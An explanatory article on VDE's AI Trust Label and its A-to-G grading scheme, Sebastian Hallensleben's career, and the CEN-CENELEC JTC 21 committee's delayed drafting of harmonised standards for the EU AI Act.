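# VDE and Sebastian Hallensleben: the AI Trust Label and European AI standards

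## VDE, its standards body DKE and Sebastian Hallensleben's posts

VDE is Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, based in Offenbach near Frankfurt. It is more than 130 years old and combines an engineers' society with standards work, product testing, certification and consulting. According to Fraunhofer EMFT's *Press Briefing*, VDE has more than 2,000 employees at over 60 locations, and its network includes around 1,500 companies and more than 100,000 volunteer experts. VDE also advises politicians, and its entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, lists digital trustworthiness and artificial intelligence among its subjects.

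In the early 2020s VDE began working on how buyers and regulators can tell whether an AI product deserves trust. It published a label that grades AI products from A to G and, with the state of Hesse, founded a company for AI quality and testing. Sebastian Hallensleben, a physicist by training, led VDE's work on digitalisation and AI in those years. He also chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. In early 2025 he left VDE for the AI testing company Resaro but remained chair of the committee.

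### How VDE, DIN and DKE fit together

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets terms, requirements or test methods for a product, service or process. Germany's national standards body is DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. This private organisation dates from 1917 and has worked in a public-private partnership since 1975. In *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a lecture on DIN's AI work, Elmas (2021) reported that DIN had more than 34,000 standards, about 36,000 experts and 69 standards committees.

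DKE, the German commission for electrotechnical standards, is a joint body of DIN and VDE. It handles electrical engineering, electronics and information technology, while DIN covers most other fields, from construction to aerospace. DIN represents Germany at CEN in Europe and at ISO worldwide, and DKE does so at their electrotechnical counterparts, CENELEC and IEC. AI does not belong clearly to either side, and the two now run joint committees for it at the national, European and international levels.

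### Where AI standards come from

Hallensleben (2025), in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, described a "three-tier standardisation landscape": global, European and national.

The global committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017 under American leadership. At the end of 2022 it had 35 member countries and 15 observers, according to DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By then it had published 14 international standards on topics such as big data and the robustness of neural networks, and had 25 more projects under way.

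Its European counterpart is JTC 21, the joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC on artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC announced it in March 2021 and date its formal start to 1 June of that year. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat. In CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the committee said it would consider international standards for adoption and write European ones where European law, values or fundamental rights call for something different. Its main task is to produce the standards for the AI Act.

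Germany's own committee is NA 043-01-42 GA. DIN started it in 2017 and turned it into a joint committee with DKE in late 2021. A year later it had more than 80 members from companies, research, politics and civil society. It is a mirror committee, which means its members settle a German position and send delegates to both SC 42 and JTC 21. The delegates present that position at plenary meetings two or three times a year. Individual experts join the European and international working groups, which can meet as often as monthly.

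Anyone with an interest may take part. But at a webinar documented in DIN and DKE's *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024), the German committee's chairman, Peter Deussen of Microsoft, appealed for firms from more industries to do so. He reported that civil society organisations, universities, the IT sector, consultancies and makers of medical devices dominated the discussion. A consensus among the participants may therefore leave out the views of much of the industry that will have to apply the resulting standards.

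### Specifications, standards and harmonised standards

A VDE SPEC is a specification that a consortium writes under VDE's rules. The consortium's members have to agree among themselves, but they don't have to involve every interested party. Standards bodies use specifications mostly for new subjects on which the market has not yet settled, and can produce them faster than standards. VDE's AI Trust Label is based on one of these specifications, VDE SPEC 90012. A company may apply a specification or cite it in a contract, but this does not by itself show that a product complies with the AI Act.

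A full consensus standard involves a wider group. Manufacturers, users, researchers, consumer groups, trade unions and public authorities can all send experts, who must reach consensus on the text. According to CEN-CENELEC, a European standard usually takes three to five years, compared with 12 to 18 months for a workshop agreement, another kind of European document. Use of the standard is normally voluntary, and consensus alone gives it no special status under the AI Act.

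A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI adopts at the European Commission's request, in support of an EU law. Harmonised standards make up about a quarter of all European standards. The path to one has several steps:

1. The Commission drafts a request and consults standards bodies, stakeholders and experts on it.
2. A committee of member states votes on the request.
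3. The European standards organisations accept it and write the standard, normally with a consultant paid by the Commission checking the text against the request and the law.
4. The Commission decides whether to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The legal effect begins only with the listing. From then on, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, explains in *AI standardisation* that the presumption applies both towards market surveillance authorities and in liability cases.

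The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A company that follows a harmonised standard on risk management is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, but must still show that its training data meet the separate requirements on data. Companies don't have to use the standard and can prove compliance in another way, though DIN and DKE expect that to mean more technical documentation. A member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if it thinks a listed standard does not fully meet the law's requirements.

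Under this arrangement, the legislature sets the aims and a committee of volunteers works out what companies must do in practice, so the chair of JTC 21 matters even to people who never read standards.

### Hallensleben's career

According to EUREL's *Dr. Sebastian Hallensleben*, a biography from his VDE years, Hallensleben worked in IT development and systems design for the financial and telecoms sectors after a doctorate in physics. He later developed international infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water, and organised exchanges between researchers, industry and policymakers. At VDE he was responsible for new products and services and for policy advice.

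| Post | Organisation | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Digitalisation and AI; by July 2024, head of AI & Digital Trust | VDE | In post by 2022; left by early 2025 |
| Chair | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | From 2021 or early 2022; still in post in August 2026 |
| Chief Trust Officer | Resaro | Since early 2025 |

It is uncertain exactly when Hallensleben became chair of JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC named the Danish secretariat but no chair when they announced the committee in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Hallensleben (2022) called himself chair in VDE's magazine in March 2022, so he took the post during the committee's first year. A slide in his autumn 2022 talk, *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, has "April 2020" beside the chairmanship, but that cannot be the date because JTC 21 did not yet exist.

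Resaro (2025) announced Hallensleben's appointment together with the opening of a second headquarters in Munich, in addition to its base in Singapore. Like VDE, the company tests and evaluates AI systems for specific uses. Hallensleben kept his European post after changing employers. CEN-CENELEC (2025) described him as chair of JTC 21 when he spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July.

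Many online biographies of Hallensleben are out of date. EUREL's still lists him at VDE, as do RegHorizon's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, which was online in August 2026, and OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, written for a 2023 event. ETSI's *Sebastian Hallensleben* correctly lists Resaro as his current employer and VDE as his former one.

VDE seems to have spread out its AI work since Hallensleben left. Its current overview of AI and digital trust directs companies to five units: DKE for standards, the VDE Institute for testing and certification, AIQ (the company VDE founded with Hesse) for AI quality, CERT@VDE for security guidelines, and VDE's technical societies for research. It lists no overall head of AI. Two of the units have new managers. Stephan Finke is managing director of DKE. Joachim Bürkle, who came from the IT subsidiary of Germany's national railway, took over AIQ on 1 July 2026,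 according to VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director of the AI Quality* (2026).

### The German Standardization Roadmap

Much of Germany's early work on AI standards went into DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which was followed by a second edition in December 2022. The federal government had adopted an AI strategy in November 2018 that made "setting standards" one of its twelve fields of action. The economics ministry then commissioned DIN and DKE to find out which standards existed and which were missing, which led to the roadmap.

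For the first edition, about 300 experts worked in seven groups on subjects ranging from ethics and IT security to medicine. A 20-member steering group led by the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster met six times in 2020 and adopted the final recommendations by consensus with the heads of the seven groups. More than 570 experts worked on the second edition in nine working groups, which also covered financial services, energy and the way people work with AI systems. A new 17-member coordination group, with a mandate from three federal ministries, replaced the steering group.

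The number of gaps they found varies by source and by what is counted. DIN and DKE wrote of "over 70" needs for standards in the first edition and, looking back two years later, of 78 needs and recommendations. In a brochure on carrying out the first edition, DIN counted 83 needs for action, of which only 46 were addressed to standards bodies. The rest included matters for research and legislation. The second edition lists 116 needs and six main recommendations.

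The longest-standing recommendation is for AI testing. In 2020 DIN and DKE called for a national programme named "Trusted AI" to develop reproducible tests for properties such as reliability and robustness, as a basis for certification. They gave it the highest priority and hoped it would lead to the first certification programme of its kind in the world. In 2022 they made much the same proposal the first recommendation in the second edition of their roadmap, this time tying it to the AI Act and asking for federal money. DIN lists DIN SPEC 92006, which covers requirements for AI testing tools, among the projects that came out of the roadmap. But at the July 2024 webinar, Susanne Kuch of Germany's national accreditation body said there were still hardly any scientifically sound test methods for AI models, and that both metrics and good reference data were lacking.

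Another proposal from 2020 was a quick initial check of how critical an AI system is. Systems that decide about people, their possessions or their access to scarce resources would have to meet transparency requirements, while harmless systems would be exempt. The German committee set up a group on a criticality matrix, and DIN's list of projects includes DIN/TS 92004, a risk scheme for the whole life of an AI system. The AI Act now does much of this by classifying systems by risk. Hallensleben told companies at the 2024 webinar that this classification lay outside the standards the Commission had requested.

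The clearest result of the roadmap is JTC 21 itself. CEN-CENELEC stated in March 2021 that they had founded the committee based on recommendations from the German roadmap and from their own response to the Commission's white paper on AI. Agreement on content has come more slowly. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a study by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues that grew out of the roadmap's working groups, compared seven documents, including the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012. Almost all of them required transparency, but they differed considerably on who should learn what about a system, and many of the definitions were vague.

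Hallensleben's part in the roadmap was smaller than his slides suggest. In his autumn 2022 talk, he listed "Steering group for German AI Standardization Roadmap" as a role on a slide about VDE and trustworthy AI. DIN and DKE's printed list of the 2020 steering group does not include him. The second edition lists him as VDE's member of the expert group, 24 people who supported the coordination group, while Dieter Wegener held the seat for DKE. The slide may have listed VDE's roles rather than his own, since its title refers to VDE.

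### Advice to the Bundestag and the labour ministry

The same slide is the main evidence for two pieces of advice to German public bodies. One entry refers to advice to members of parliament in connection with the Bundestag's study commission on AI, a temporary body of parliamentarians and outside experts. The commission delivered its final report in October 2020, so any contribution to its work must predate that. The other entry is a framework for the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs on the quality of AI training data.

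Hallensleben gave no date or document for either entry. EUREL's biography supports them only in general terms, with a reference to advice and frameworks for the German parliament and federal ministries. He quite plausibly did this work, given his post and VDE's habit of advising politicians. It is unclear what he recommended or whether the ministry ever used the framework.

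## The AI Trust Label and the Hesse testing hub

The AI Trust Label originated in *From Principles to Practice*, an April 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group. VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, led the group. The report's 17 authors included philosophers, computer scientists and engineers, and Hallensleben is listed first.

By then well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines existed. Nearly all of them named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency, but companies had little guidance on applying these values, and watchdogs had nothing specific to check. The group proposed a label modelled on the energy efficiency label, with a letter grade for each of six values.

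### The VCIO model

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency is too abstract to check directly, so criteria define when a product fulfils it. Indicators are questions about each criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. Christoph Hubig, a philosopher in the group, laid the foundation for this approach in 2016.

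None of these steps follows logically from the one above it. The group illustrated this with Hubig's example of a lake. People who drink the water want a low phosphate level, but a low level is worse for the fish. People can agree that water quality matters and that phosphate is worth measuring, and still disagree about which level is good. The group wanted everyone with a stake in that decision to negotiate it.

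After comparing existing guidelines, the group settled on transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. In a tally of 21 documents that Hallensleben showed in his autumn 2022 talk, privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. The group also covered matters such as the working conditions of people who label training data. Only one of the 21 documents dealt with issues of that kind.

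The proposal combined the label with a risk matrix by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how much people depend on the decision. For example, a recommendation algorithm may be harmless when it picks clothing adverts but not when it controls access to medicines. The matrix has five classes, from uses that need no rating to uses that regulators should ban. For a class in between, a regulator could require at least a B on every value.

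### VDE SPEC 90012

VDE published the label half in April 2022 as a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022). It uses the group's model but had different backers. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated it, and Hallensleben led the project. Andreas Hauschke of VDE wrote the specification with his colleague Stefanie Hildebrandt, who also managed the project. Seven of the 2020 report's 17 authors took part.

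Ten of the 17 other experts in the project group worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing company TÜV Süd. The rest came from universities, a research institute and the think tank iRights.Lab. None came from a consumer organisation, and VDE published no draft beforehand. So companies whose products the label might grade had a large say in what earns an A. This probably made the text more usable in industry, but it is a weak basis for a label aimed partly at consumers.

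The consortium reduced the six values to five. It renamed justice as fairness and put environmental sustainability under it.

| Value | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets; documentation of the system's operation; intelligibility; accessibility | 12 |
| Accountability | Processes over the life cycle; liability; human oversight | 11 |
| Privacy | Data processing; protection of personal data; consent and information | 8 |
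| Fairness | Fairness during development; working and supply chain conditions; ecological sustainability | 12 |
| Reliability | Robustness by design; robustness in operation | 10 |

The first criterion for transparency, T1, is the documentation of data sets. Its first indicator, T1.1, is the question of whether the maker has documented where the data came from. These are the observables:

| Grade | What the maker has documented |
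|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of how the data were handled, who collected them and by what method |
| B | Structured datasheets on the same points, but with gaps |
| C | Incomplete information on these points, without structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information on the data's origin |
| G | Nothing |

There is no E or F for this question. The other indicator, T1.2, covers characteristics of the data, such as whether there is enough data for the system's purpose and whether it could introduce bias.

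Most of the 53 indicators, like T1.1, check what a company has documented, organised or disclosed. To get the highest rating for reliability, a maker has to justify its choice of metrics, test the system live and monitor it in use, but no indicator sets a maximum error rate. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned that relying only on process checks could invite "fig leaf behaviour" by large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It recommended combining them with checks on the system itself. A minority of the specification's indicators do check the system itself, for example how anonymous the data are.

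### How the grades add up

Every answer has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. To grade a criterion, assessors average the scores of its indicators, round the result to a whole number and turn it back into a letter. They then average the criteria in the same way to grade the value, and each criterion counts equally. Three kinds of indicator have special rules:

- **Negative anchors** are necessary conditions. A G on one of them makes the whole criterion a G. At F or better, it counts like any other indicator.
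- **Positive anchors** are sufficient conditions. An A on one of them makes the whole criterion an A. Below that, it counts like any other indicator.
- **Skippable indicators** drop out of the average if they don't apply to the product. Questions about handing control to a human operator, for example, make sense only for some systems.

If a product contains several models or data sets, the weakest one determines the answer, so a single badly documented data set lowers the grade for T1.1.

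Suppose a product gets a B for the documentation of its data, a C for the documentation of its operation, an A for intelligibility and an E for accessibility. The average is

(1 + 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1.75

which rounds to 2, so the product gets a C for transparency.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt wrote that scores "are rounded to the next integer". This could mean the nearest whole number or the next one up, and their example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings. An average of 1.75 becomes 2 either way. But a product with three As and a B averages 0.25, which is an A if rounded to the nearest whole number and a B if rounded up.

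A more serious weakness is that anchors work only within a criterion. A company that did nothing to prevent discrimination during development gets a G for that criterion. If it does everything asked of it on supply chains and the environment, it gets an A for each of the other two fairness criteria. The average is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, so the product gets a C for fairness. Similarly, one of the three privacy criteria consists of a single yes-or-no question about whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that answers no can still get a C for privacy.

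Even within a criterion, little seems to prevent good ratings from offsetting bad ones. The specification's tables mark one positive anchor, on the anonymity of data, and apparently no negative ones. Hallensleben used the origin of the data as his example of a negative anchor on his slides, but the published tables list it as an ordinary indicator, T1.1. A company with no record of where its data came from can therefore get a D for T1 if it has documented the data's characteristics perfectly.

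The AI Ethics Impact Group had advised against averaging results like school marks, where a B can make up for a D. It preferred to set minimum requirements for each grade, as with water quality, where too much phosphate spoils the rating whatever the salt level. The group regarded every indicator as necessary, since checking a system for bias, for example, achieves nothing if nobody deals with the bias found.

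It also warned that once a product meets the minimum for a B, its maker has little reason to improve on single indicators. Averages give more credit for such improvements, which may be why the consortium chose them. But they can hide the failures a buyer most needs to know about. Capping the value's grade whenever one criterion gets a G would have prevented the worst cases and kept most of the incentive to improve.

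### No minimum, no risk level and no overall grade

VDE SPEC 90012 deliberately sets no minimum grades and does not tie a product's grades to how risky it is. In *Operationalising Trust*, Hallensleben (2023) called the acceptable level for a given application "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction". He presented the label as a middle way between writing moral rules into standards, such as whose life counts for more in an accident, and merely prescribing procedures such as ethics boards. Governments and buyers would make the moral decisions, using the label to compare products.

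The consortium kept the label but left out the risk matrix. A C for reliability might be fine in a music app but unacceptable in a hospital, and the label does not show buyers which grade a given use requires. The 2020 group had argued that both the label and the risk assessment were needed to judge whether a system was ethical in a given situation. The AI Act now sorts systems by risk but does not refer to the label's grades.

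The grades also depend on the product's use more than the group suggested. The group argued that software for predicting reoffending would get the same rating in a parole hearing as in planning a prisoner's return to society. But several indicators in the specification refer to the intended purpose, the people affected and the conditions of operation. A new use can change all of these, so an assessor would have to evaluate those indicators again.

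The decision to give five separate grades and no overall grade is easier to defend. Values can conflict, since a more transparent system may protect privacy less, and buyers have different priorities. A single letter would hide this. However, separate grades make the label much less simple than the energy label it is modelled on. Shoppers can use energy labels to rank two fridges at a glance, but they can't rank two AI products that way if one has an A for privacy and a D for transparency and the other has the reverse.

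### Who may award the label

Hallensleben's slides from 2022 and 2023 describe a licensing scheme under a new body called the AI Trust Alliance. A company would join the Alliance, sign a licence agreement and register its product. It could then declare compliance based on its own evaluation or hire an approved certifier to audit the product. A public database would list labelled products.

The 2020 group's initial idea was to let makers declare grades E to G themselves but require an independent assessment for A to D. The slides show no such limit. Self-declaration is cheaper and had political support. According to Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), a review from an EU-funded project, 14 member states had called for more self-certification of AI. But companies have an interest in good grades, and many observables are vague enough to allow generous answers. One, for example,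 requires users to have "well understood" a system's intended uses.

In July 2023 Hallensleben still described the Alliance as "under construction", and there is no sign that it ever opened. There is also no public evidence that any product carries the label. The entry *AI Trust Standard & Label* in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases. VDE promotes the specification in its current overview of AI and digital trust but names no labelled product there. Companies may have used the specification internally to set development targets, which would leave no public trace.

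### The French and IEEE versions

VDE soon looked for partners abroad, since a label that only German companies recognise is of limited use. On 10 October 2022 it agreed in Paris to work with Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI that had 30 million euros of state funding and included Airbus, Renault and Thales. According to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), the partners wanted to create a joint label by 2023 and later extend it to the rest of Europe. Hallensleben was convinced that only products with the label would eventually succeed in the market, even worldwide.

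The joint label did not appear on time and was still only planned in November 2024, more than two and a half years after VDE published its specification. That month, the partners published a joint specification with the engineering organisation IEEE and Positive AI, a French association of companies. It combined VDE SPEC 90012 with IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics and Positive AI's own framework. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) called it "a foundation for an AI Trust label" and invited others to help develop one.

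The joint specification keeps graded scores but has six principles, which closely follow the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Human oversight and environmental well-being, which VDE had placed under accountability and fairness, became part of the main headings. Accountability no longer has its own heading.

The partners handed the text to IEEE, where a working group is turning it into a standard called P8000.1. The standard restores accountability as a principle, bringing the total to seven, each with its own score. IEEE plans to let assessors select criteria that suit regional laws and cultural values, so results may be harder to compare across borders than the partners once hoped. The working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* lists P8000.1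 as an active project authorised on 4 June 2026. A rating service and a certification programme are supposed to follow.

### AIQ

Hallensleben used a slide in his autumn 2022 talk to present a broader perspective, "from AI Ethics to AI Quality", and to advertise an AI Quality Summit near Frankfurt Airport that November. A month after the summit, VDE and the state of Hesse founded AIQ, the AI Quality and Testing Hub. The company met a need shown by VDE's earlier work. The German roadmap had called for reproducible tests of AI systems, and certifiers would have had to check what companies declared for the label.

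According to VDE, AIQ evaluates and audits AI systems and issues quality certifications, with a seal that companies can show to customers, partners and regulators. VDE presents this seal separately from VDE SPEC 90012, so it may not be the A-to-G label. VDE does not explain in its overview which properties AIQ tests for the seal, how VDE and Hesse split ownership of the company, or who funds it.

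VDE advertises AIQ's audits as independent, but it also helped write the criteria for trustworthy AI and sells advice to companies that have to comply with the AI Act. A company could therefore take advice from VDE and then have VDE's own joint venture audit it. Hesse's involvement may make the audits somewhat more independent of VDE, but clear rules on separating the two services would be more convincing.

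### The MISSION KI quality standard

AIQ and VDE worked on a quality standard for MISSION KI, a German national initiative on AI and the data economy. The other partners were the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab. An earlier VDE announcement also listed the company CertifAI as a partner. In it, Manfred Rauhmeier of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, said the standard had to be "usable, proportionate and adaptable".

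The partners presented the standard in Berlin in November 2025. It is voluntary and covers AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. As VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) explains, the Act imposes only transparency requirements on limited-risk systems. The standard is meant to help companies, especially start-ups and smaller ones, show customers, investors and public purchasers that their products are good.

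It has six dimensions: data governance, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* sets out the procedure:

1. The company describes how it will use the system.
2. It analyses what needs protection in that setting, which determines the requirements that matter most.
3. It rates the system against these requirements with a VCIO catalogue.
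4. It documents its tests and other evidence.
5. It validates the findings, issues a report and continues to monitor the system.

The MISSION KI standard keeps the VCIO model. It is also connected to the label through the joint specification of 2024, which MISSION KI used in its work, according to the IEEE Standards Association. But the second step clearly departs from VDE SPEC 90012, because the requirements now depend on the use. This is closer to the 2020 proposal, in which the label and the risk assessment belonged together, and it addresses the objection that a grade means little without its context.

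Companies carry out the assessment themselves with an open-source tool, and the final report shows how far they meet the requirements and where they could improve. This is useful for development, but customers have to trust the company's own account. By February 2026, VDE was offering companies outside help through the service described in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

It is unclear how many companies have applied the standard. In the launch announcement, VDE named the organisations that developed it but no company that had completed an assessment. Public purchasers could encourage companies to apply the standard by asking for the test report in their tenders, a use VDE suggests.

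## JTC 21 and the standards for the EU AI Act

VDE's label and the MISSION KI standard are voluntary, but the AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, the workplace and the courts. JTC 21 has to turn these requirements into standards that companies can follow. By late October 2026, a year and a half after the original deadline, only one of the main standards was complete.

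### The Commission's request

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, in a request known as M/593:

1. risk management
2. the quality and governance of data sets
3. record-keeping through logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management at companies that provide AI systems
10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

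The AI Act was still a draft at that point and entered into force only in August 2024. In June 2025 the Commission issued an amended request, M/613, to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC must report their progress every six months, including how they have involved small companies and groups such as consumers and workers.

The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In May 2025 Hallensleben expected a separate request for these later that year. The Commission had not issued one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity.

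### What the chair may decide

About 200 experts from some 25 countries work directly in JTC 21, and more than 1,000 others follow its work in national committees. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the chair of such a committee runs its meetings and guides its secretariat but has no vote. The chair must try to reach a unanimous decision or, failing that, a consensus. If neither is possible, the national members can decide by majority, and the committee records any sustained opposition.

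Hallensleben chairs JTC 21, but others hold most of the power over its standards. Experts in five working groups write the drafts, and national standards bodies vote on them. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which every national member has a seat, appoint the chair, approve the work programme and rule on appeals. The Commission then decides whether a finished standard gets legal effect. Hallensleben is therefore not solely responsible for the committee's standards or its delays.

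The rules require a chair to "maintain strict impartiality" and to set aside their national point of view. The passage on chairs does not mention employers. Hallensleben has worked for Resaro, which tests AI systems, since early 2025. At a Polish workshop that May, he presented the committee's timetable and a Resaro initiative to work with companies to develop quality metrics for specific uses of AI.

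### EN 18286, from draft to Official Journal

EN 18286 covers quality management and supports Article 17 of the AI Act. Work on it began with an argument over whether Europe needed its own standard, because ISO and IEC already had ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI in organisations. According to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001.

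Hallensleben told the group that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act well, since the standard deals with an organisation and its processes while the Act deals with products. The European Commission also rejected the standard as a way to meet Article 17, partly because of what it means by risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, but the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert feared that the international definition would let companies weigh human rights against profit.

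JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what suited European law and change the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument had by then delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The standard then went through these stages:

1. **Drafting.** A working group on operational matters wrote the text. The Commission reviewed it in February 2025 together with all the other drafts. On 14 October 2025 the group agreed on a draft unanimously, as reported in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation produces with members of JTC 21.
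2. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies collected comments from anyone interested and voted on the draft. This stage ran until 22 January 2026.
3. **Comments.** After an enquiry, the working group goes through the comments and updates the text.
4. **Formal vote.** National bodies normally vote again on the final version. In October 2025 the technical boards allowed JTC 21 to skip this vote if the enquiry went well, but it is unclear whether EN 18286 took the shortcut.
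5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC published the standard in October 2026. Their members have to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.
6. **Listing.** The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on a Spanish engineering site.

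Companies that follow EN 18286 now benefit from the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that it covers.

The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards. Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest, since Ernst & Young also has people in JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. The Commission relies instead on staff from its AI Office and its Joint Research Centre, whose expertise it considers sufficient. They use a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed on, which requires, for example, that a standard be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible.

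### The other standards

All the other standards that the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026. ETUC's newsletter shows how far the main ones had got a year earlier:

| Standard | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group going through requests to change the draft |
| EN 18284, quality and governance of data sets | Working draft expected in December |
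| Managing bias | Working draft expected in December |
| EN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | New scope agreed, drafting under way |
| EN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | New scope agreed, drafting under way |
| Cybersecurity | Draft with the Commission for a preview before the enquiry |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging, led by ISO | Three-month ballot due to open on 18 November |

According to the *CEN and CENELEC Annual Report 2025*, EN 18284 went to public enquiry in November 2025, but ETUC was still expecting a working draft at that time. ETUC's account is more detailed and comes from people close to the work. CEN-CENELEC may have confused the standard with EN 18286, which was at the enquiry stage that month.

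### Why the standards are late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, less than two years after its request. Standards usually take three to five years, and for more than a year after the request the experts did not have the final text of the law. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that one too.

The experts also disagreed about what kind of standard to write. Hallensleben said that many participants preferred descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones. But many international AI standards contain mostly recommendations, and only requirements can support the presumption of conformity. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the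 work at ISO. This is hard to verify, and the real disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001 would have taken time even without such a plan.

The Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Hallensleben's timetable from that May scheduled most of them for public enquiry from the third quarter. According to ETUC's November overview, EN 18286 was the only one of the requested European drafts to have reached that stage.

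By then the technical boards had intervened. On 30 September 2025 they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through the enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. In mid-October they added two exceptional measures. They let JTC 21 skip the formal vote, and they asked it to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. These groups would finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the full working groups for final comments.

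Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC did not report their reasons, but both measures have obvious drawbacks. National bodies lose a second chance to reject a text, and people outside the small groups see it only when it is nearly finished. This is hardest on organisations that can afford only one or two experts. Hallensleben drew up a plan with the heads of the working groups and projects to carry out the measures while taking the concerns into account.

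The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so but was considering guidance for companies. The legislature then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. It gave the missing standards as one reason. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

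Even this may be tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from an agreed draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard would need an agreed draft by the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027, and companies would have no time to apply it before the duties begin.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its participants may not reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, or whom others described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the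 list.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete, and it could not confirm every name. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. The group saw no reason to assume a bias, but consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising this work on LinkedIn. The count shows a large corporate presence, though not necessarily a majority.

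The group's points about national bodies are stronger, because those bodies hold the votes. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office, while a small company or charity can usually join only one. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch AI committee, and civil society held two of the 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. These employees have to present the position their national committee agreed on, but they can also help shape it. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

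This matters more for AI than for most products. Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. Under the AI Act they also have to protect fundamental rights, so a committee may end up deciding how much bias is tolerable in a system that selects job applicants.

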